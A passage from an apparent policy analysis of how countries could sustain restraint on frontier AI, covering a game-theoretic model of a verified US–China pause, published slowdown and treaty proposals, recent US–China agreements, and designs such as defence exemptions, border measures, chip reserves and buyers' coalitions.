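The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. A country that watched only the gap between the two countries' models could be misled, because that gap has not changed.

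Gan gets very different dates by changing the inputs:

- If both countries also promise to do the same safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The research makes the pause safer and therefore worth more to both.
- At half the price of monitoring, it lasts until month 31.8. By then so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a cheat could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.
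- At double the price, the agreement never begins.
- If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a cheat, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. It also ends then if computing power doubles every three months.

None of these dates predicts how long a real treaty would last. Gan notes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the price of monitoring is also invented. The payoff table also uses milder risks than Gan's own simulation, which puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 percent. At that level of risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would be empty and no amount of monitoring would deter the rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the agreement starts to work at month 6.1, but it lasts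 only until month 10.4. If a race is much less dangerous, the countries gain little from avoiding one, and the agreement fails almost at once at the baseline price. An agreement therefore needs both governments to fear a race, but not so much that they would stay paused after catching the other cheating.

The game also treats any overtaking as a serious loss, although in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause the leader was overtaken and still finished first. For monitoring, the game counts only the resources required. But inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is idle may also learn where it is vulnerable to attack, and a government might refuse to admit them for that reason alone.

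Similar rivals find it harder to reach an agreement. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, too quickly for the agreement to begin at Gan's baseline price. This is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, because the measured gap between their public models has recently been about four months or less. A long delay before negotiating could make an agreement harder if China builds up its chip supply and relies less on copying American models.

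The most direct remedy under the model is to limit chips as well as training. If neither country added computing power during the pause, the time to respond would stop shrinking. But both would have fewer chips for hospitals, banks and other customers, so the pause would cost far more than in Gan's example.

### Slowing down, racing or stopping

Most public proposals fall well short of a verified mutual pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in three steps:

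1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

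Amodei argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that today's models are strong enough. He thinks that if companies gained even a year or two before AI reached critical levels, they could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

Anthropic took the first step without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with outside evaluators. The step resembles one of Osgood's opening concessions because it is small, public and verifiable. But it is aimed mainly at other American companies. The Chinese government would have to trust Anthropic's evaluators before their work could help it judge whether an American slowdown was real.

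The third step is harder to reconcile with Osgood's method. In his second essay, Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls protect the lead that would let American companies slow down. But China's leaders may see the plan as a request to slow down while accepting fewer chips. China would have more reason to agree if the United States offered to relax some controls once inspectors had confirmed that China was complying, although chips are difficult to take back if China later stops complying.

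Opponents argue that any slowdown helps China. The Chinese government could promise to hold back and carry on in secret, much as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. American companies would find secrecy harder because of a free press and outspoken employees. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were already involved in cyberattacks.

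This objection is serious for a long unilateral halt, but weaker for a short or partial slowdown, or one that China has to match under inspection. Bessent also said China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips and the technology around them. If he is right, the United States has more room to slow down than his argument about the lead suggests.

In Gan's game, a larger lead would make an agreement end sooner. The agreement would last almost nineteen months if the leader could expect half of the control in a race, but less than three months if it could expect 60 percent. The follower would get a smaller share of whatever the two countries preserved by cooperating, so it would have less reason to keep the agreement. This is a reason to doubt some racers' hope that a larger lead would persuade China to negotiate on better terms.

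Others want to stop altogether. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would keep countries from building superintelligence for at least twenty years. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's stricter duties begin, and require members to keep their AI chips in places inspectors could monitor.

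The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Without such a ban, a limit on computing power would not stay effective for long. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a run of 10²⁴ operations could do after five years what takes about 180 times as many operations today. But the research ban is probably the weakest part of the treaty, because finding out what a few researchers are testing on a small cluster is far harder than counting chips.

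The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a later halt. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, let AI advance to the level of top human experts, then pause from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and both countries would open up their research. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's baseline agreement, so Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring or strict limits on new chips. But governments would have several years to develop the inspection methods, time they would not have under a treaty signed this year.

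### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

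Under the White House fact sheet, the United States and China will "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese State Council's text makes the same commitments but uses the term "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and in November in the Chinese one.

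These commitments are thin. According to Stan, the fact sheet does not define an incident, so it is unclear whether a laboratory would have to lose control of a model before anyone used the channel. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The two militaries may have made more progress. Wang (2026) reports in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

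Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He at one point spoke of "any military decisions" but at others only of major operations, which would leave out most drone strikes. In the official Chinese account, which Xinhua also published in Russian, Xi said more generally that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions that week.

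The military understanding is a promise about using AI, like those that Patell and Guest examine, and an outsider would struggle to check it. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher but cannot show whether an officer or a program approved the launch. Both countries may keep the promise anyway, because neither wants its own machines to start a war.

The September and November agreements do not limit how large a model either country may train or how fast it may proceed. The two countries also continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its new limits on chips and foreign data centres. China did not break off the talks over them, which suggests both governments can keep narrow safety talks separate from the chip dispute. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably spend more time on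 tariffs than on AI.

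## Rules and institutions that withstand pressure

Until its rivals agree to match its restraint, a country has to sustain it through its own laws or with the help of allies. Whether the restraint lasts depends heavily on how the country designs its rules. A feature that helps it withstand tariffs may do nothing about a rival's military progress, and some features undermine one another.

### Narrow scope and defence exemptions

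A government can reduce every kind of pressure by restricting less. A rule that covers only the most serious dangers, such as models that could help someone design a pathogen, does little harm to a country's trade or military strength. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, predicts that most of the economic gains will come from using AI. A country that buys its frontier models could therefore set strict rules for their developers without slowing its growth much, provided the developers keep selling there.

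However, a narrow rule may miss the danger. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that thresholds based on computing power or model size are brittle and encourage companies to restructure around them. A rule can also bind the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can backfire, presumably because the developer leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. Well-chosen standards for both can benefit both, because each can rely on the other's effort. This supports binding frontier developers directly, but the model includes no foreign rival, so it does not show whether such a standard would survive competition from abroad.

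A defence exemption addresses the fear that restraint will give a rival a military edge. The EU's AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so military leaders who worry about falling behind have little reason to campaign against the law. The word "exclusively" matters because a frontier model usually has both military and civilian users. If one military customer were enough to exempt a model, developers would look for one to avoid the law.

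The American and Soviet governments could keep to the 1963 test-ban treaty because it exempted underground tests, but each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. An exemption from an AI rule is likewise harmless only if the exempted activity does not pose the danger the rule is meant to prevent. Exempting targeting software would not weaken a ban on selling models that help make pathogens. But exempting military training runs would defeat a pause meant to prevent loss of control, because a model that escapes from a military laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company.

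### Staying ready to resume

A leading country could accept a pause more easily if it knew it could restart quickly. It would need chips, electricity, secure copies of its best models and people who still knew how to train one. Kennedy doubted in 1962 that good scientists would wait around for nuclear tests that might never happen. The United States partly solved this problem after its last nuclear test in 1992 by giving its weapons laboratories a large, demanding programme of computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. It has also aimed to be able to resume testing within two or three years, and the pause has lasted more than three decades.

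A government could similarly pay AI researchers to test existing models, improve security and study safety during a pause. The nuclear programme costs billions of dollars a year, and an AI version might cost more because companies pay researchers so well. It would also have to restart much faster. In Gan's game, a two-month delay in restarting shortened the agreement from almost nineteen months to about eleven.

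The country can also make its legal limits depend on what its rivals do. The American law behind the 1992 testing pause banned nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country carried one out. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, which lifted the ban, but the United States still did not test because their weapons did not threaten its lead. The law allowed the government to resume testing but did not require it to. If it had, Pakistan could have ended American restraint by itself.

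An AI clause would be harder to write because different measures of a rival's progress give different results. Suppose a law lifts a cap on training when the best foreign model is less than four months behind. DeepSeek's April 2026 model would have lifted the cap under DeepSeek's own tests but not under CAISI's, and American developers would have had a reason to prefer DeepSeek's result.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. For a cap on AI training, Finke recommends a fixed term, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest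 construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might leave members bound while an outsider caught up.

A country acting alone could adopt the same combination in its own law. But Finke points out that with fixed terms, developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare to expand as soon as they do, and lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure.

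### Equal treatment and border measures

A foreign government has a weaker complaint against a rule that applies to everyone equally. In 2009 the United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but allowed menthol ones, which were mostly American. The WTO's appeals body ruled in 2012 that this was discriminatory. The United States kept the ban after a settlement with Indonesia, but the discrimination had made it harder to defend. By contrast, Australia required all companies to sell cigarettes in the same plain packaging from 2012, and the WTO rejected the complaints against it.

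Wording an AI rule equally for all developers may not be enough to protect it from foreign pressure. The EU's threshold for stricter duties is the same for every developer, but most of those that have probably crossed it are American, so American officials can say the rule discriminates in practice. The EU can answer that the threshold is based on the hazard, as long as it does not exempt its own developers whenever they approach it.

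Equal treatment does not stop companies from moving the restricted activity abroad. The EU faced this problem with its carbon market and responded with a border levy on steel, cement and some other goods. As Carbon Brief's *Can carbon border adjustment mechanisms help tackle climate change?* explains, importers pay according to the carbon dioxide that making the goods released. Leaving aside the free permits that some European producers still receive, the charge on a tonne of steel is roughly

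emissions per tonne × (EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad).

If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the carbon price is 80 euros in the EU and 30 in the exporting country, the importer pays the EU a carbon border levy of 100 euros per tonne of steel. A steelmaker therefore gains much less by moving abroad to sell to Europe. The foreign government also has a reason to raise its own carbon price, since it would collect money that otherwise goes to the EU. The levy entered its definitive phase in 2026, according to Ghersinich Eckers in *The EU's carbon border adjustment*, so evidence on its long-term effects is still thin, but Carbon Brief reports that the levy is already influencing climate policy abroad.

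*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a similar policy for AI, in which democracies would make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards and take "digital border measures" against uncertified AI agents. This is closer to certification than to a levy, which is sensible for grave hazards. A levy can cancel the cost advantage of dirty steel, but charging a developer for skipping a biological weapons test does not make its model safer.

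Charges might suit less extreme risks. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests tradable permits for the computing power used in large training runs. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run, and countries could recognise each other's audits. Christoph accepts that computing power is a poor measure of harm and that developers might split their work to stay below the permit threshold.

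A government that adopts a border measure also has to decide which foreign rules count. Boute notes that the carbon levy credits foreign carbon taxes and trading schemes but not emission standards, which critics call discrimination against countries with a different climate policy. Boute partly defends the levy because exporters can report their actual emissions and so benefit from any foreign rule that reduces them. An AI border rule could likewise accept any credible test of the model itself, whichever country's procedure was used.

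Even a well-designed border rule protects only sales at home, and domestic developers still bear its cost when they sell abroad. Foreign exporters can also sell elsewhere. Eco-Business' *Rethinking Europe’s carbon border adjustment mechanism* reports that India is looking for other markets to reduce the levy's impact.

### Retaliation and compensation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, is meant to discourage trade threats. It applies when a foreign state uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a decision. Tariffs meant to weaken the AI Act would closely fit that definition. The EU could respond by imposing its own tariffs, excluding foreign companies from public contracts, restricting their services and investments, or reducing the protection of their intellectual property.

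The procedure would take about fifteen months if every stage ran to its usual limit, almost as long as the EU's delay to its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI. The Commission normally has four months to investigate, and member governments then have about ten weeks to decide whether coercion is taking place. The Commission may take six more months to judge whether countermeasures are justified, and these can start up to three months later. The law allows faster action in justified cases.

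The EU had never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument by January 2026, according to *The EU’s “Trade Bazooka”* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley. In *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) blame a lack of political will, since the legal powers already exist. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, by the European trade policy think tank GTPO, links that reluctance to the vote required to declare that coercion is occurring. It examined 27 episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest hit seven countries, but at least 15 must vote for the declaration, so at least eight would have to risk retaliation over a dispute that was not theirs. GTPO proposes letting the Commission make that finding while governments keep control over the response.

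Retaliation is therefore a weak defence for a coalition whose members suffer unequal losses. Compensation can help by reducing the number of people who demand a concession. When China retaliated against American farm goods in 2018 and 2019, the US government offered farmers up to 28 billion dollars, which probably helped it keep its own tariffs in place. The Commission has announced a solidarity mechanism, due in December 2026, for member states facing coercion. *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China* (Chen, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the mechanism would need money while governments are arguing over the EU's next budget.

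Compensation works best against narrow threats. The EU could easily have covered the cost of American retaliation over hormone-treated beef, but it could hardly cover higher duties on all its exports to the United States. If the US imposed such duties in response to an AI rule, taxpayers would eventually ask whether the rule was worth it.

### Reserves and coalitions of buyers

A country can prepare to be cut off from supplies by storing what it would need until it found a replacement. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recommends stocks of inputs that have no substitute, several suppliers, and the ability to move work from one provider to another. A country cannot stockpile access to a closed model, but it can download open-weight models and keep staff and chips ready to run them. A tested fallback could have served most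 users during the 18-day loss of Anthropic's Fable 5.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle powers buy and maintain joint stocks of advanced chips. Even their own AI projects depend on American supplies. For example, Noetra, a Japanese effort to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Chips are a worse reserve than oil because they become outdated, so a government would do better to use them and replace them regularly.

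A coalition can also make member countries too valuable for developers to avoid. Suppose a developer would earn 20 million euros a year in each of three countries, but meeting their testing rules would cost 30 million a year per country. It would stay out of all three. If the countries accepted one another's tests, it would pay 30 million to earn 60 million, and would enter. The Bennett School (2026), a policy institute at Cambridge, suggests that small coalitions let members use different rules that achieve equivalent security and accountability.

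Brookings proposes a stronger bond, in which members commit to buying AI from one another for critical services such as hospitals and power grids. It expects the United States to push back, for example by attaching conditions to chip licences or using its security relationships to discourage countries from joining. There is already some sign of this in a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported on in August. The letter, addressed to countries that had signed an American statement on AI, said that joining Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of buyers.

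The coalition would be safer with its own frontier model, but Reed reports that Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, puts the cost for a group of allied democracies at around 500 billion dollars over four years. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* also makes the case for importing American AI. A buyers' coalition that only coordinates its tests would be far cheaper than building a rival model or buying everything from its members, and it would give the United States less to object to.

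### Designs that work against each other

Putting a rule in the constitution protects it from lobbying. Austrian voters narrowly rejected a finished nuclear power station in 1978, parliament then banned nuclear power, and in 1999 it made the ban constitutional. The ban has held although neighbouring countries run reactors. But a constitutional rule is hard to correct, and enough outside pressure can still change it. Germany put a limit on government borrowing in its constitution in 2009. In March 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine and American protection in doubt, parliament voted by a two-thirds majority to exempt most defence spending from it.

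AI rules are likely to need more correction than either of these, because nobody knows which capabilities will be dangerous in three years. A legislature could entrench the duty to test models and the regulator's independence and budget, but let the regulator update the tests. It could also make the rules harder to loosen than to tighten.

Keeping chips and researchers during a pause creates a different conflict. They reassure a country's own generals but worry its rival, because they make the pause easy to abandon. Japan has promised not to build nuclear weapons, but its nuclear power programme has left it with about 45 tonnes of plutonium, and China regularly objects to the stockpile. A paused country could reduce such suspicion by keeping its researchers busy with safety work and letting inspectors monitor its chips.

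Reserves can also make restraint harder to verify. Barnett warns that states expecting a global ban might stockpile chips to continue AI work unmonitored. From outside, such a stockpile would look much like the reserve that Brookings recommends. A government could avoid this confusion by declaring its reserve and keeping it in data centres open to inspection. Barnett would also prefer small buyers to rent computing power rather than own chips, which would keep the chips in a few large, visible places. But renters can lose access immediately if the owner's government orders a cut-off.

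Open-weight models are the best protection for a country that fears losing access to AI, because suppliers cannot take them back. This also prevents regulators from recalling a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Governments cannot easily promise equal treatment while favouring coalition members in their purchasing. If a safety law favours members' suppliers, an excluded exporter can plausibly call it protectionism. Governments could lower this risk by keeping purchasing preferences out of the safety law and defending them separately on security grounds.

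### What delay can make impossible

A government that delays restraint until it can solve these conflicts may lose the power to act. Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments that would make AI harder to restrain. Four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places that governments do not track. The other five, all technical, are almost impossible to reverse. They include better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

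Better methods gradually undermine any cap on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and authorities can reliably find clusters of more than 100 chips. The same training would fit on 100 chips after a little over six years at the slow end of that range, or about twenty months at the fast end.

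Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because a government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove this to a rival. Developers make many copies during training, and the weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The government would therefore have to monitor every chip that could run the model.

Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance and therefore recommends acting early. The proposed first steps are cheap and slow nothing down:

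- tracking existing chips and building location checks into new ones
- keeping chip production concentrated in a few countries
- developing ways to distinguish training from ordinary use
- making developers report their models' capabilities and any incidents
- exchanging information with rival states

These steps should attract less pressure than a pause because a country that takes them gives up almost none of its lead. But keeping chip production concentrated keeps other countries dependent on a few suppliers, so middle powers have reason to resist that part of the plan.

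Barnett's argument gives good reason to hurry with rules on frontier training, but less reason to hurry with rules on particular uses. The EU can still regulate AI in hiring in December 2027 almost as well as it could have in August 2026, although more people may suffer unfair decisions in the meantime. But it could not withdraw a dangerous open-weight model released during the delay.

### One testing rule in three countries

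Suppose a leading country, a large market and a dependent country adopt the same rule. Before a company releases a frontier model in any of them, that country's independent inspectors have up to three months to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The inspectors can block the release if the model could do either.

| | Leading country | Large market | Dependent country |
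|---|---|---|---|
| First pressure | Competitive loss | Trade threats | Developers stay away, or their government cuts off supply |
| Designs it could afford | Expert inspectors, secure facilities, readiness to resume, export controls | Equal treatment, certificates at the border, retaliation, compensation | Narrow scope, recognition of foreign tests, a buyers' coalition, open-weight fallback |
| Early signs of erosion | Frequent security waivers, shorter tests, more untested internal use | Repeated delays, unfilled enforcement posts, exemptions for models already on sale | Automatic approvals, guidance in place of binding duties |

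In the leading country, developers would complain that foreign competitors could release models sooner. A three-month test would shorten the country's lead by three months, which is tolerable if the lead is eight months but uncomfortable if it is four. The United States could start with a shorter test. Trump's voluntary reviews give government agencies 30 days with a model before its release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). A rule that covers only release leaves a larger gap, because a company could use an untested model internally for months to build its successor. Requiring the test before internal use as well would protect the leading country more.

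Foreign governments would be the first to complain to the large market, because most of the developers it tests are foreign. The market could shorten delays by accepting the leading country's test results. This would remove one ground for complaint, but if the leading country later weakened its tests, the market's protection would weaken too. It would therefore need enough inspectors of its own to check some of the results.

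Instead of protesting, a developer that expected to earn little in the dependent country could simply not apply for a test. The country would then go without the best defensive models, while criminals could use models almost as good. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes this danger for states that produce no frontier AI. Automatically accepting a certificate from a larger market would keep the models available and require almost nothing of the country.

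It could also commit itself entirely to American or Chinese technology in return for guaranteed access, which Chatham House considers the most coherent option for many middle powers. But the supplier could later break that guarantee. The American order against Anthropic's models covered Britain, even though Britain is one of America's closest allies.

Most countries without frontier developers have not yet adopted a rule this strong. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost every body set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on its findings. Enforcement in these countries has often been weak from the start rather than weakened by pressure.

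Where a binding rule does exist, it can lose most of its effect without any change to the law. Suppose the rule applies to 90 percent of dangerous models, inspectors properly test 90 percent of those, and developers fix or withhold 90 percent of the ones that fail. The regime then stops about 73 percent of dangerous releases:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

If waivers reduce coverage to 60 percent and unfilled posts reduce proper testing to 50 percent, the regime stops only 27 percent. The figure could be lower, because a company with a dangerous model has more reason than others to seek a waiver.

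Some signs of erosion are ambiguous. A regulator that never issues a fine may be timid, or companies may be complying. A postponement may give inspectors time to prepare, as some defenders of the EU's delay argued, or it may be the first of several. A regulator that has hired nobody by the new date is more worrying. A legislature could require quarterly figures on waivers, vacancies, completed tests and blocked releases, which would help it notice a decline before a dangerous model was released.
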